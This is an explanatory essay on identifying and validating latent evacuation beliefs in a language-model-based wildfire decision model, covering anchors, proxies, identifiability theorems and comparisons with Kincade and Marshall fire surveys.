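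Observing residents' actions over several steps would not show how much each resident had to lose, because preferences can last from one step to the next just as beliefs do. A woman who stays at every step may have felt safe throughout, or she may have been frightened throughout but unwilling to leave the horses.

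## What can be added to pin the beliefs down

When people's actions don't settle what they believe, a modeller has to add something else, such as a constraint on the model, an experiment, answers from the people themselves, or a fuller record of what they did. Each removes only some of the ambiguities and relies on an assumption that may be false. For each one, we need to know which ambiguity it removes, what it assumes, and how a researcher would notice if the assumption had failed.

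### Telling the model which way is "yes"

An *anchor* is an outside constraint that ties a belief variable to its intended meaning or direction. The wildfire model needs an anchor for direction because actions fit a belief and its opposite equally well. Chen and colleagues build their anchor into each belief's starting score.

They prompt the language model twice with the same news. One prompt says that the resident already held the belief, and the other says that she did not. This produces two embeddings, $\mathbf{h}^{\text{yes}}$ and $\mathbf{h}^{\text{no}}$. The model mixes them according to $p$, its own probability that she held the belief at the previous step, and compares the mixture with each of them:

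$$\mathbf{h} = p\,\mathbf{h}^{\text{yes}} + (1-p)\,\mathbf{h}^{\text{no}}, \qquad \phi^{\text{base}} = \tau\big[\cos(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{h}^{\text{yes}}) - \cos(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{h}^{\text{no}})\big]$$

The cosine measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the anchor. The model adds a trained correction to this score.

Chen and colleagues describe the contrast as the language model's semantic direction, which suggests a verdict on whether the news supports the belief. The formula does something narrower. Suppose both embeddings have length 1 and the cosine between them is $c$. The score is then

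$$\phi^{\text{base}} = \frac{\tau\,(1-c)\,(2p-1)}{|\mathbf{h}|}$$

which is positive when $p$ is above one half and negative when it is below. The news can change the size of the score, through $c$, but not its sign. With $c = 0.9$ and a strength of 15, a previous probability of 0.8 gives a score of about 0.91, which on its own would make the current probability 0.71. At a strength of 3 the current probability would be 0.55.

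The anchor mostly carries a "yes" forward from one step to the next. It would carry a reversed "yes" forward just as well, so something else has to determine which direction means "yes". That most likely comes from the wording of the prompts, which also feeds the trained correction, and from the model's starting beliefs, which appear to come from residents' own answers about the time before the fire.

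Chen and colleagues retrained the model with a weaker anchor and with no anchor. The belief rows below show Spearman correlations with the survey.

| | Strength 15 | Strength 3 | Strength 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home damaged or destroyed | 0.33 | 0.34 | −0.32 |
| Neighbourhood damaged or destroyed | 0.41 | 0.40 | −0.33 |
| Own injury | 0.30 | −0.26 | −0.25 |
| Own death | 0.18 | −0.13 | −0.23 |
| Others injured | 0.38 | 0.27 | −0.34 |
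| Others die | 0.38 | 0.30 | −0.32 |
| Agreement on belief pairs | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy, intermediate actions | 0.844 | 0.868 | 0.870 |
| Accuracy, final decision | 0.916 | 0.847 | 0.856 |

Without the anchor, the model ranks residents nearly as well as before, but in reverse order. The six correlations have an average absolute value of 0.30, compared with 0.33 with the anchor at full strength. All six probably changed sign together because the beliefs share one set of trained weights, so the changes were not independent.

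Training on actions seems to find a scale along which residents differ, and the anchor determines which end means "yes". But the scale doesn't come from the actions alone, because the model builds it from the language model's embeddings of the news.

Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the anchor has little effect on predictions holds for the intermediate actions, but accuracy on the final decision fell by six or seven percentage points. Relabelling alone can't change any prediction, so the retrained models must also differ in some other way. If the anchor mainly carries beliefs forward, weakening it also weakens the model's memory, which could lower accuracy on the final decision because that decision comes after all the news. Chance differences between training runs could also explain the drop.

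The agreement on belief pairs did not show that beliefs had been reversed. Reversing two beliefs together preserves both the correlation between them and the sign of their interaction, so reversing all six leaves all 15 correlations unchanged. More surprisingly, the agreement at strength 3 was still 0.62, although cleanly reversing two of the six beliefs would change the sign of 8 of the 15 correlations. The measure only compares which pairs are more strongly correlated and which less, so a researcher should also check whether the correlations are positive.

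A few simple checks can reveal that an anchor points the wrong way. One is to train the model several times, from different random starts and at different strengths, and see whether the signs stay the same. Another is to check that the model reproduces an undisputed fact, such as that embers in the garden make people think their home is in more danger. A third is to collect a few labels. If the true correlation between the inferred belief and residents' ratings is 0.33, the correlation in a sample of 50 labelled residents would have the wrong sign only about 1% of the time. If the true correlation is 0.18, this would happen about 11% of the time.

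### Changing what is at stake, or what people know

To separate how likely a resident thinks the fire is from how much she would lose, a researcher can change one of the two by a known amount and see how her choices change. An anchor does not help with this.

The two residents in the earlier example both leave if leaving costs less than 100. The first thinks there is a 10% chance of fire and would lose 1,000 by staying if it came. The second thinks the chance is 50% and would lose 200. Suppose a neighbour now gives each of them a painting worth 200 to look after, which they will take with them if they leave and must pay for if it burns. The painting is no evidence about whether there will be a fire, so their beliefs should stay the same. The first resident will now leave at any cost below 0.1 × 1,200 = 120, and the second at any cost below 0.5 × 400 = 200.

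Suppose instead that there is no painting, but each resident has an alarm known to sound in 80% of cases where fire will reach the house and in 20% of cases where it won't. When the alarm sounds, Bayes' rule raises one resident's probability of fire reaching the house from 10% to 31%, and the other's from 50% to 80%.

| Leaves at any cost below | Thinks 10%, would lose 1,000 | Thinks 50%, would lose 200 | Thinks 50%, values depend on the fire |
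|---|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| With the painting | 120 | 200 | 120 |
| After the alarm | 308 | 160 | 308 |

Either change distinguishes the two residents. The alarm is four times as likely to sound if the fire is coming as if it isn't, so hearing it raises a resident's belief from $p$ to $4p/(1+3p)$. If her possible loss hasn't changed, the highest cost she accepts grows by a factor of $4/(1+3p)$. For one resident it grows from 100 to 308, a factor of 3.08, which gives $p = 0.1$. For the other the factor is 1.6, which gives $p = 0.5$.

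The last column shows what this assumes by describing a resident who thinks the chance of fire is 50% but values money and trouble differently depending on whether the fire comes. Her utilities are rescaled as in Tsakas's formula, so she counts the painting as 40 rather than 200 and matches the 10% resident in every row. A better alarm would not help tell the two apart, because Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the same number for both.

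The calculation also assumes that people believe what they are told about the alarm and draw the right conclusion. Suppose the 10% resident treats the alarm as only twice as likely to sound if a fire is coming as if not. Her belief rises to 18%, she leaves at any cost below 182, and the formula gives her a starting belief of 40%. A researcher could catch this error by using a second alarm that is nine times as likely to sound if a fire is coming. If she treats it as only three times as likely, the same calculation gives a starting belief of 32.5%, which should match the first answer but doesn't. However, the researcher can't use the second alarm to detect values that depend on the fire.

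Another way to use information is to look at how often people respond to it. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) discusses a method of this kind by Jay Lu, which uses choices made after many independent signals. Suppose someone leaves whenever the alarm sounds. She expects it to sound 26% of the time if she thinks the chance of fire is 10%, and 50% of the time if she thinks the chance is 50%. How often she leaves would then reveal her belief, provided that the alarm really sounds as often as she expects. Tsakas objects that the method needs a great deal of data and doesn't suit events that happen once, which would include the fire on the hillside.

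No county will issue unreliable warnings in a real evacuation for the sake of research, but it might be able to compare households on either side of a warning boundary, or before and after it starts lending out horse trailers. The comparison must change either the news residents receive or their stakes, but not both. The model must also keep the two separate, for example by letting horse ownership affect actions but not beliefs about the fire. The wildfire model does not, because its prompts for beliefs and for actions both refer the language model to the resident's history.

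Economists face the same problem with competing firms, whose prices depend both on their costs and on what they expect their rivals to do. In *Identification of Firms' Beliefs in Structural Models of Market Competition*, Aguirregabiria (2019) lets a firm's beliefs be any function of its information, even if they are mistaken, and works out what can be recovered from each of several kinds of data.

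### Asking about something she has no stake in

Neither the painting nor the alarm works when the value of money depends on what happens. In Tsakas's example, a woman thinks her paralysed husband has a 10% chance of recovery, but a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers, so she bets as if the chance were 90%.

Tsakas proposes asking the wife about something else. Suppose doctors are testing a promising drug and have entered her husband in the trial without telling him. He has a 50% chance of getting the drug and a 50% chance of getting a placebo. She knows this, but she doesn't know which he got. The method has four steps.

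1. Ask her how likely it is that he got the placebo, supposing that he recovers. She says 12.5%.
2. Ask her the same, supposing that he stays paralysed. She says 75%.
3. Find the overall chance of recovery, $x$, that makes these answers average to the 50% she was told: $0.125x + 0.75(1-x) = 0.5$, so $x = 0.4$.
4. Work out the chance of recovery on the placebo. The chance that he got the placebo and recovers is 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.05. Dividing by the 0.5 chance of the placebo gives 0.10.

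A placebo does nothing for a man who doesn't know he is in a trial, so this 10% is also what she believed before anyone mentioned the drug. The same answers show that she would give him a 70% chance if she knew he had received the drug.

The researcher can pay her for accurate answers without distorting them. In step 1 she earns money only if her husband recovers. A dollar is worth a lot to her if he does, but it is worth the same whether he took the drug or the placebo, so the factor of 81 applies to both possible answers and cancels.

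Tsakas calls the drug-or-placebo question a *proxy*, which is different from the proxy ground truth used to test a model. For the proxy to work, she must know the odds of the two treatments, one treatment must leave her original belief unchanged, and her two answers must differ. Most importantly, once she knows whether her husband has recovered, she must not care which treatment he got. She would care if the drug had nasty side effects, for example.

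Tsakas compares this with instrumental variables, a method economists use to estimate cause and effect. Both replace an assumption that is hard to defend with one that is easier to defend. For example, it is much easier to believe that a loving wife doesn't care which pill her husband took, once he is well, than that she doesn't care whether he recovers.

The easier assumption still can't be proved. Tsakas shows that choices can reveal that a person has a stake in the proxy, but can't establish that she has none. Choices also can't confirm that she accepts the stated odds or that the placebo leaves her belief unchanged. A researcher could check whether two unrelated proxies give the same belief.

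The proxy must also be strongly related to the outcome. If the wife rounds her answers to 10% and 80%, the method gives 8.6% instead of 10%, which is close enough. But if she thought the drug would raise his chance only from 10% to 14%, her exact answers would be about 42% and 51%. If she rounded those to 40% and 50%, the method would give a zero chance of recovery.

Mistakes in her reasoning can also distort the result. If she is too cautious and draws a conclusion only half as strong as Bayes' rule would (the square root of the right odds), the method returns 20% instead of 10%. Tsakas suggests measuring this tendency in separate tasks where the correct answer is known, then correcting for it. If the tendency is measured exactly, the corrected result is 10% again.

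A drug trial is a lot of work to get one probability. For many questions, a researcher could instead use a forecast whose source is uncertain. The researcher could tell the woman on the hillside that a forecast predicts the fire will reach her road, and that half of all such forecasts come from a trained analyst and half from a program that guesses at random. The questions are then how likely it is that the analyst made the forecast if the fire does reach the road, and if it doesn't.

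Tsakas points out that "half" must refer to the forecasts that gave this particular result. Suppose instead that half of all forecasters are analysts, who are right 80% of the time. Someone who thinks the chance of fire is 10% should then conclude that there is a 34% chance that an analyst made this forecast, while someone who thinks the chance of fire is 90% should conclude 60%. These odds were supposed to be known, but they would depend on the belief the researcher is trying to measure.

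Nobody will ask these questions during a fire, so the method seems better suited to a survey before the fire season. There it could show whether what people stand to lose badly distorts their answers to ordinary questions about risk.

According to *Belief Identification in Populations* (Chambers, Masatlioglu and Muniz-Langle, 2026), questions that would reveal one person's complete beliefs may not reveal how beliefs are distributed in a population if the data are anonymous totals for each event. For example, the totals might show that half of a town's residents are sure their home will burn and half are sure the road will close, but not whether these are the same residents. Researchers therefore need to keep each person's answers together.

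### Using reported beliefs in training

It may be simpler to ask people what they believe and give the answers to the model. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) argues that economists should measure expectations directly, as probabilities, instead of assuming them, because many combinations of preferences and expectations fit the same choices.

For example, a student's decision about how long to stay at school depends on how much she thinks schooling will raise her earnings. If researchers know both her decision and her expectation, they can learn how the expectation leads to the decision. Researchers who know only the decision have to assume what she expected, and if they assume wrongly, they will also be wrong about how she decides.

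The wildfire survey asked for agreement on a scale from 1 to 5, and one resident may answer 4 where another with the same belief answers 3. The stated probabilities that Manski prefers can be just as mistaken, but a 30% chance means the same thing for everyone and can be used directly to calculate expected loss.

Even a small number of measured beliefs could distinguish Models A and B, which predicted identical leaving rates. Of 100 residents who saw embers, Model A predicts that about 80 think their home is in danger, and Model B predicts about 67. That gap is roughly three times the variation expected by chance. After a phone call, the predictions are 30 and 33, so 100 answers would be too few to tell the models apart. Measuring beliefs is therefore most useful in the situations where the two models' predictions differ most.

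The crudest way to use such answers is to treat them as the true beliefs of the residents who gave them. A more careful way is to treat them as noisy indicators, which are additional evidence about a belief that remains latent. Transport researchers do this in *hybrid choice models*. These combine a model of choices with a model of how people answer survey questions. With one survey answer $r$, the wildfire version would be

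$$p(a, r \mid o) = \sum_{\mathbf{b}} p(a \mid \mathbf{b})\; p(r \mid \mathbf{b})\; p(\mathbf{b} \mid o)$$

The new factor, $p(r \mid \mathbf{b})$, gives the probability of each answer for someone with those beliefs. Suppose 70% of people who believe their home is in danger answer 4 or 5, compared with 20% of those who don't. In Model A, a woman who left after a phone call had a 63% probability of holding the belief. If she also answers 4 or 5, that probability rises to 86%. For a neighbour who stayed but gives the same answer, it rises from 10% to 27%.

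In *A theoretical framework explaining evacuation travel behaviour in bushfires*, Kuligowski, Morrison and colleagues mention hybrid choice models as a way to include psychological factors, which most evacuation travel models leave out. They add that researchers first need a theory of which factors belong in the model. To develop one, they analysed interviews with 52 people who had lived through Australian bushfires. They found that feelings of responsibility for others were linked to how people travelled. None of the six wildfire beliefs quite covers these feelings.

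In *On the (im-)possibility of deriving transport policy implications from hybrid choice models*, Chorus and Kroesen (2014) object to using hybrid choice models to recommend changing people's attitudes. One reason is that choices also shape attitudes, as when someone who drives to work every day grows fond of driving. Another is that most studies question each person only once, so they can show that people with different attitudes travel differently, but not that a person would travel differently if their attitude changed.

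Both objections apply to fires. A resident who left may remember being frightened because fear explains the trouble she went to. The formula above can't represent this, because in it her action and her answer are related only through her belief. The model would then exaggerate how strongly fear makes people leave, and a county that relied on it might expect too much from frightening leaflets. Asking people before the fire would partly address this, as would comparing the same person's answers and actions over several steps. The wildfire survey covers several steps, but residents described them all afterwards.

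Vij and Walker (2016), in *How, when and why integrated choice and latent variable models are latently useful*, question the common claim that adding latent variables improves the fit to people's choices. Averaging out the latent variables leaves a formula that predicts choices from observed facts, and a sufficiently flexible model without latent variables can use those facts directly and fit at least as well. So if a belief model predicts evacuations better than a simple model without beliefs, the reason may be that the simple model wasn't flexible enough. Vij and Walker do see other benefits in including latent variables, such as more precise estimates and a clearer account of why people choose as they do.

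Training on survey answers also makes them less useful for testing. If the wildfire model had learned from the 1–5 ratings, its agreement with them would no longer be an independent test of the beliefs it inferred. A compromise is to train on some residents' ratings and test on the others', but this only tests whether the model can predict ratings. If everyone's memory is distorted in the same way, the model will learn the distortion and still do well on the test. Training on the ratings for property and testing on those for injury is somewhat better, and testing on behaviour not used in training is better still.

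### Models with a proof of identifiability

Machine-learning researchers have looked for conditions under which a latent-variable model is identifiable from its data alone. The best-known result comes from Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*. An ordinary variational autoencoder is not identifiable, because one can rotate its latent variables, for instance, and adjust the rest of the model so that the data are exactly as probable as before. Their version adds an observed variable $u$, such as the time or a category, and lets the prior depend on it:

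$$p(x, z \mid u) = p(x \mid z)\; p(z \mid u)$$

Here $z$ stands for the latent variables and $x$ for the data. Changes in $u$ shift the latent variables in different ways, and a rotated model usually can't reproduce all the shifts.

The wildfire model already has this structure, with the news as $u$, the beliefs as $z$ and the action as $x$. But the wildfire data don't meet most of the theorem's conditions.

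The theorem requires the latent variables to be continuous and independent of one another once $u$ is known, but the wildfire beliefs are yes-or-no and interact. With six latent variables whose averages and spreads both change, it also requires at least 13 values of $u$ that shift them in sufficiently different ways. Combining the news with residents' backgrounds might supply 13 values, but if embers raise all six beliefs together, seeing more embers does not shift the beliefs in a new way.

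The hardest condition is that different values of the latent variables must produce different actions in the data, apart from random noise. One choice among four reactions can't determine the values of six variables. A phone's record of when someone left, which way she drove, whom she called and where she stopped might provide much more information, though it would raise privacy concerns.

Kivva and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, later removed the need for $u$ by assuming that the latent variables form a mixture of bell-shaped clusters and that the network generating the data is piecewise linear. These assumptions determine the latent variables only up to stretching, shifting and mixing. Mixing is a serious problem for beliefs, because a recovered variable could be half "my home is in danger" and half "I might be injured".

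An older result suits yes-or-no beliefs better. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, study people who belong to hidden groups and whose observed responses are independent within each group. With two groups, three yes-or-no responses are enough to determine the size of each group and how its members respond, but not which group is which. The exceptions are special cases, such as when a response doesn't depend on the group.

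Three responses from each person would distinguish Model A from Model B. If someone made three separate decisions after the same phone call, each following the models' leaving probabilities, the chance of deciding to leave all three times would be 16% in Model A and 31% in Model B, even though the chance of leaving in any single decision is 38% in both.

Six beliefs make 64 groups, so the requirement is higher. It must be possible to divide the responses into three sets whose numbers of possible outcomes, each capped at 64, add up to at least 130. The survey's three reactions have four options each, so they give only 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. Seven such reactions would be enough, since sets of three, three and one give 64 + 64 + 4 = 132. This is a sufficient condition for a model with no other structure, so fewer reactions might be enough for the wildfire model.

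A phone record or a detailed interview could supply seven reactions to the same beliefs. It is harder to ensure that the beliefs stay the same throughout and that nothing else connects the reactions. For example, a woman who has already loaded the car is more likely to leave, whatever she now believes. A proof of identifiability also doesn't establish what the hidden groups are. If horse owners consistently behave differently from everyone else, the model may recover two groups perfectly, but those groups may be people with horses and people without. Showing that a group has anything to do with belief would still require an anchor or a survey.

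| What is added | Ambiguity it removes | What it assumes | How one would notice a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic anchor | A belief or its opposite | The prompts and starting beliefs point the right way | Signs change between training runs, or embers appear to reassure people |
| Known change in stakes | Probability or loss | Beliefs stay fixed, and values do not depend on the fire | Changes of different sizes imply different probabilities, though values that depend on the fire stay hidden |
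| News of known reliability | Probability or loss | Stakes stay fixed, people use the news correctly, and values do not depend on the fire | Alarms of different reliability imply different starting beliefs, with the same blind spot |
| Tsakas's proxy | Probability or loss, even if values depend on the outcome | No stake in the proxy once the outcome is known, accepted odds, correct updating | Choices reveal a stake, or two proxies give different beliefs |
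| Reported beliefs in training | A belief or its opposite, and how strongly beliefs affect actions | Answers reflect the belief held at the time, whatever the person then did | Answers given before and after the action disagree |
| Several actions under the same beliefs | How common a belief is and how strongly it affects actions | Beliefs stay fixed, and only they connect the actions | Further actions do not fit the pattern, or the groups match something else, such as owning horses |

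## Checking inferred beliefs against a post-event survey

Anchors and extra data can tie a belief variable to its intended meaning, but they don't show that the beliefs a model infers are the ones people held. Chen and colleagues compared the wildfire model's inferred beliefs with ratings that residents gave months after the fires, and found modest agreement. How strongly this supports the model depends on how accurate the ratings are, and on how well one could predict them from knowing who saw flames and who only got a text message.

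### Two fires and two surveys

The Kincade fire burned in Sonoma County, California, from 23 October to 6 November 2019, and officials ordered about 186,000 people to leave. *Modeling Evacuation Decisions in the 2019 Kincade fire in California*, by Kuligowski, Zhao and colleagues, reports on an online questionnaire that they opened a year later and advertised through local news, Facebook, community groups and personal contacts.

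The Marshall fire was much faster. It started on the morning of 30 December 2021 and forced more than 30,000 people to leave suburbs near Boulder, Colorado, the same day. For *Analyzing Risk Perception, Evacuation Decision and Delay Time* (2023), Forrister, Kuligowski and colleagues surveyed residents about five months after the fire, recruiting a few through social media and most through a survey company's panel.

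| | Kincade | Marshall |
|---|---|---|
| Delay after the fire began | 12 to 15 months | About 5 months |
| Residents analysed | 270 | 191 |
| Women | 77% | 62% |
| Age | Median 55 to 64 | Mean 38 |
| Heard from officials that they should leave or get ready to | 73% | 65% |
| Heard it from someone they knew | 44% | 56% |
| Saw flames or embers before deciding | 13% | 28% |
| Left | 80% | 69% |

Neither paper gives a response rate. An openly advertised survey can't have one, because nobody knows how many people saw the advertisement. People with dramatic stories may also have been more likely to answer. McCaffrey, Wilson and Konar, in *Should I Stay or Should I Go Now?*, partly avoided this problem by posting questionnaires to the owners of 1,500 randomly chosen properties in each of three American counties. But only 46%, 36% and 22% of the owners in those counties replied, and the fires they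 were asked about could have happened up to three years earlier.

It is also unclear which Marshall residents the wildfire model used. Forrister and colleagues started with 294 valid responses and analysed 191, mainly because many of the other respondents lived outside the affected area. *From Perceptions to Decisions* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the researchers who built the wildfire model, reports 334 valid responses, 54% of them from people who evacuated. That is well below 69%, so the choice of whom to include can change even basic facts such as the evacuation rate.

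### What the ratings can stand in for

For each kind of warning a resident reported, the survey asked her to think back to that moment and rate the six beliefs from 1 to 5. For example, it asked how much she had believed "my home would be damaged or destroyed by fire" after first hearing from officials. Someone who heard from officials, got a call from a friend and then saw embers would rate each belief three times.

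These ratings are a *proxy ground truth*, an imperfect independent measure that stands in for a belief nobody can observe. They can serve as one because the model was not trained to predict them.

The ratings may still have influenced the model, even though the training objective leaves them out. The researchers tried five styles of prompt and three anchor strengths, and removing the anchor reversed the sign of every correlation. They don't explain how they chose the anchor strength. If they looked at the correlations first, the ratings helped to determine which model they chose. They chose the first-person prompt because earlier research favoured it, and they don't seem to have picked it for the best result. Across the five prompts, the correlation for the resident's own death ranged from 0.10 to 0.26, and it was 0.18 in the main version.

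Chen and colleagues compare ranks because the model gives probabilities and the survey gives ratings from 1 to 5. Probabilities of 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 for three residents would therefore score the same as 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, so the test can't show whether the probabilities are the right size.

Chen and colleagues also say that ranking helps because people use the scale differently, so their ratings are not directly comparable. But ranking removes only distortions that everyone shares. Suppose two residents get the same three warnings, and the model gives both of them probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. One rates her belief 1, 2 and 3. The other, who rates everything higher, answers 3, 4 and 5. The model's probabilities are in the same order as each resident's ratings, but the Spearman correlation across all six ratings is only 0.61. To remove differences in how people use the scale, a researcher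 has to compare ratings within each resident.

### How closely the model agreed

The table gives results for the version built on Qwen3-8B. The intervals and the last column were calculated from the published correlations. The last column assumes bell-shaped data without ties, so it is only a rough guide.

| Belief | Correlation | 95% interval | Chance of ranking two residents correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
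| Home damaged or destroyed | 0.33 | 0.20 to 0.45 | 61% |
| Neighbourhood damaged or destroyed | 0.41 | 0.28 to 0.52 | 64% |
| Own injury | 0.30 | 0.16 to 0.42 | 60% |
| Own death | 0.18 | 0.04 to 0.32 | 56% |
| Others injured | 0.38 | 0.25 to 0.49 | 63% |
| Others die | 0.38 | 0.25 to 0.50 | 63% |

The model would be right about 61% of the time when picking which of two residents had been more worried about her home, compared with 50% for a coin flip. That's a real improvement, but not enough to rely on when judging a single family.

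On most of the six beliefs, the model did better than the other systems the researchers tested, including a language model that answered the question directly. This suggests that training added information the language model didn't already have.

The intervals require a sample size, which Chen and colleagues don't state, but their p-values for all six beliefs match those from a standard test on 189 cases. The intervals treat these cases as independent, which they may not be. The paper doesn't explain whether a case is a resident or one resident's rating after one warning. Forrister and colleagues also note that several adults in a household may have answered, and that they had no way to link adults from the same household.

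Repeated ratings from the same person probably make little difference. In the two published samples, residents reported about 1.4 kinds of warning each, so 189 ratings might come from roughly 130 people. Even if each person's ratings repeated one another, the interval for the home belief would widen only to between 0.17 and 0.48. Most of these correlations are therefore unlikely to be due to chance. The intervals don't include differences between training runs, which could be larger.

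A regression in the Kincade study provides a benchmark for the correlations. Kuligowski and colleagues used 22 facts about each resident to predict a combined score for how likely she had thought injury and death were when she made her decision. The regression explained 26% of the variation, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.51. It was fitted to the same scores it predicted, and one of the 22 facts was how strongly the resident had believed that her home and neighbourhood would burn. It would have done worse without those advantages, so a correlation of 0.30 or 0.40 may not be far below what anyone could achieve from a resident's circumstances.

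### Why injury and death came out lower

The correlations were lowest for the beliefs about the resident's own injury and death. Chen and colleagues point out that most residents gave these statements low ratings, which they attribute to optimism bias. When most answers are the same, there is little variation to predict.

We can estimate how much this matters. If the model gives every resident a different probability and a share $p_k$ of them choose answer $k$, the highest Spearman correlation it can reach is

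$$\sqrt{1 - \sum_k p_k^3}$$

If residents used all five answers equally, the maximum correlation would be 0.98. If instead 70% answered 1 and the other four answers drew 12%, 8%, 5% and 5%, it would be 0.81. The other four beliefs have an average correlation of 0.37, and reducing it in the same proportion (0.81/0.98) gives 0.31.

That is almost exactly the result for injury, but well above the 0.18 for death. The average would fall to 0.18 only if over 90% of residents had given the lowest rating. The same ratings for death also correlated better with other versions of the model, at 0.33 when the model had only two beliefs and 0.26 when its prompts used probabilistic wording. So skewed answers may well explain the result for injury, but only part of the result for death.

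The low ratings may not show optimism either. The Kincade fire killed nobody and injured one civilian, so a resident who thought she was very unlikely to die was right.

### Beliefs that go together

Chen and colleagues ranked the 15 pairs of beliefs by how strongly the two beliefs in each pair rose and fell together, and the model's ranking agreed with the survey's at 0.66. A much simpler model might do as well. Three of the pairs consist of nearly identical statements, which people very likely answer alike: damage to the home and the neighbourhood, the resident's own injury and death, and the injury and death of others. Suppose these three pairs have the strongest correlations in the survey. A model that ranked the three equal first and the other 12 equal last would then agree with the survey at 0.69.

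So 0.66 doesn't yet show that the model learned how beliefs influence each other. A fairer test would leave out the three obvious pairs and check whether the model ranks the other 12 correctly. The published p-value of 0.007 is also calculated as if the 15 pairs were independent, although they come from only six beliefs. A researcher could instead shuffle the names of the six beliefs in all 720 possible orders and count how often the agreement reaches 0.66.

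### Beliefs that change over time

Two further measures follow residents from one warning to the next. One asks whether the model's beliefs change most when residents change what they are doing. It adds up the changes in all six probabilities between two steps and then calculates *Cohen's d*, the difference between two averages divided by their typical spread:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean change when the action changed} - \text{mean change when it did not}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

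For example, averages of 0.9 and 0.5 with a pooled standard deviation of 0.8 would give a $d$ of 0.5. The full model had a higher $d$ than versions without interactions between beliefs or without memory of earlier beliefs.

This is useful to know, but the formula doesn't include the survey's belief ratings, so a model whose belief variables merely encoded the action would score very well on it.

The other measure, *dynamic time warping*, does use the ratings. It compares two sequences after stretching them in time to match as closely as possible, and the full model had the smallest remaining distance. Stretching is helpful when two people say the same word at different speeds. With only three steps, though, it can hide errors about when a belief changed, which are the most interesting kind. Suppose the survey, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, gives 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8 for a resident who became alarmed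 when her neighbour rang. The model gives 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, which places her alarm one step late, when she saw the embers, but the distance after stretching is zero.

The order of the steps may also be a problem. The questionnaire asks about officials, then about people the resident knew, then about flames and embers. But Kincade residents who saw flames or embers mostly saw them on 23 October, whereas the most common dates for a first official order were 26 and 27 October. If the model takes the steps in the order of the questionnaire, it reverses the order of events for these residents. The surveys asked when each warning arrived, so the researchers could have sorted the warnings by time, but they don't mention doing so.

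Chen and colleagues used clustering to sort the trajectories in the ratings into three types, a number they chose themselves rather than found in the data. They call the types panic (belief keeps rising), recovery (it rises and then falls) and calm (it stays about the same). If the order is wrong, some of the people who seem to panic were calming down.

### Noisy ratings and informative warnings

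Ratings record beliefs imperfectly. Someone who chose 4 might choose 3 if asked the same question a week later. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in ratings that is not this kind of random noise. Noise lowers a correlation, and the standard correction divides it by the square root of the reliability.

As an illustration, suppose that the ratings have a reliability of 0.6. The correlation for the home belief then becomes

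$$\frac{0.33}{\sqrt{0.6}} \approx 0.43$$

The correction also changes the interval to between 0.26 and 0.58. It assumes that the errors are random and unrelated to the model's predictions. If residents all misremember in the same direction for the same reasons, dividing by a number below 1 makes a misleading result larger.

The warnings could inflate the agreement between the model's probabilities and the survey ratings. People who see flames at the end of the road tend to be more worried than people who get a text message, and a language model has learned this pattern. Both measures may follow the severity of the warning without having anything else in common. A *partial correlation* estimates how well they agree among people who got equally severe warnings.

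For a second illustration, suppose that severity correlates at 0.7 with the model and at 0.4 with the survey. The same 0.33 becomes

$$\frac{0.33 - 0.7 \times 0.4}{\sqrt{(1-0.7^2)(1-0.4^2)}} \approx 0.08$$

Almost all the agreement has gone. With 189 cases, we couldn't distinguish the remaining 0.08 from zero. We would need about 1,200 independent residents for an 80% chance of detecting it.

Judging by the published studies, the real answer could differ between the two fires. In the Kincade survey, seeing flames or embers had a correlation of only 0.16 with the combined score for injury and death. Using 0.16 instead of 0.4 gives a partial correlation of 0.31, so the warnings would explain very little of the agreement. In the Marshall survey, Forrister and colleagues left beliefs about damage to the home, neighbourhood and town out of two regressions because those beliefs were so closely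 related to fire cues and to pre-fire worry. For these beliefs, the warnings could explain much of the agreement.

We need to know what the model adds beyond mapping warnings to beliefs. A model that did only that would still be partly right, because flames do frighten people, but a planner can rank flames above text messages without training a model.

### Orders that work without fear

The Kincade survey can also be used to test one of the model's main assumptions, that news affects what people do only through their beliefs. Kuligowski and colleagues predicted who would leave from the combined score for injury and death, residents' backgrounds, and the warnings they had received. Among people with the same score and otherwise similar answers, the odds of leaving were about six times as high for those who had heard of an evacuation order. Yet getting an official order was almost uncorrelated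 with the score (0.01).

Many people seem to have left because someone told them to, without becoming more afraid for themselves or others. Beliefs about property, which this regression did not include, might explain some of the difference, and the regression can't fully account for fear using a noisy score. The wildfire model has no direct path from an order to leaving, so it may exaggerate how frightened these people were. A researcher could check this by comparing the inferred beliefs with the ratings separately for residents with and without an order. If the model overestimates fear only for residents with an order, it needs the direct path.

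### What people remember a year later

Residents already knew how the fire had ended when they answered the survey. The Sonoma County fire had destroyed 374 buildings, and the Marshall fire had destroyed 1,084 homes and killed two people.

Ordinary forgetting makes the ratings noisier and so lowers the correlations, but hindsight could raise them. Suppose that people who saw flames were more likely to lose their homes, and that people who lost their homes now remember having expected it. The model gives higher probabilities to people who saw flames, so its probabilities will correlate with these memories even if nobody expected the loss at the time. Training the model without the ratings doesn't prevent this, because seeing flames is related to both the probabilities and the ratings.

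One test for hindsight is to compare people who saw much the same things, some of whom lost their homes and some of whom didn't. If those who lost their homes report much stronger beliefs, hindsight is a likely reason, although the fire may also have looked worse from where they stood. One test for forgetting is to calculate the correlations separately for the two fires, since Marshall residents had five months to forget and Kincade residents had at least twelve, but the fires also differed in many other ways. A better test would be to question the same people within weeks of a fire and again a year later.

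People may also adjust their memories to fit what they did. In the Kincade survey, leaving correlated at 0.36 with belief in damage to the home and neighbourhood. That belief may have led people to leave, or people who left may have later remembered a stronger belief than they held at the time. We can't tell from the correlation how much each effect contributed.

The model is partly protected against this because the beliefs it reports are predicted from what a resident heard and saw, without using her own action. But if an evacuation order makes people leave, and leaving makes them remember being afraid, a model that links orders to fear will match their memories even if they weren't afraid at the time.

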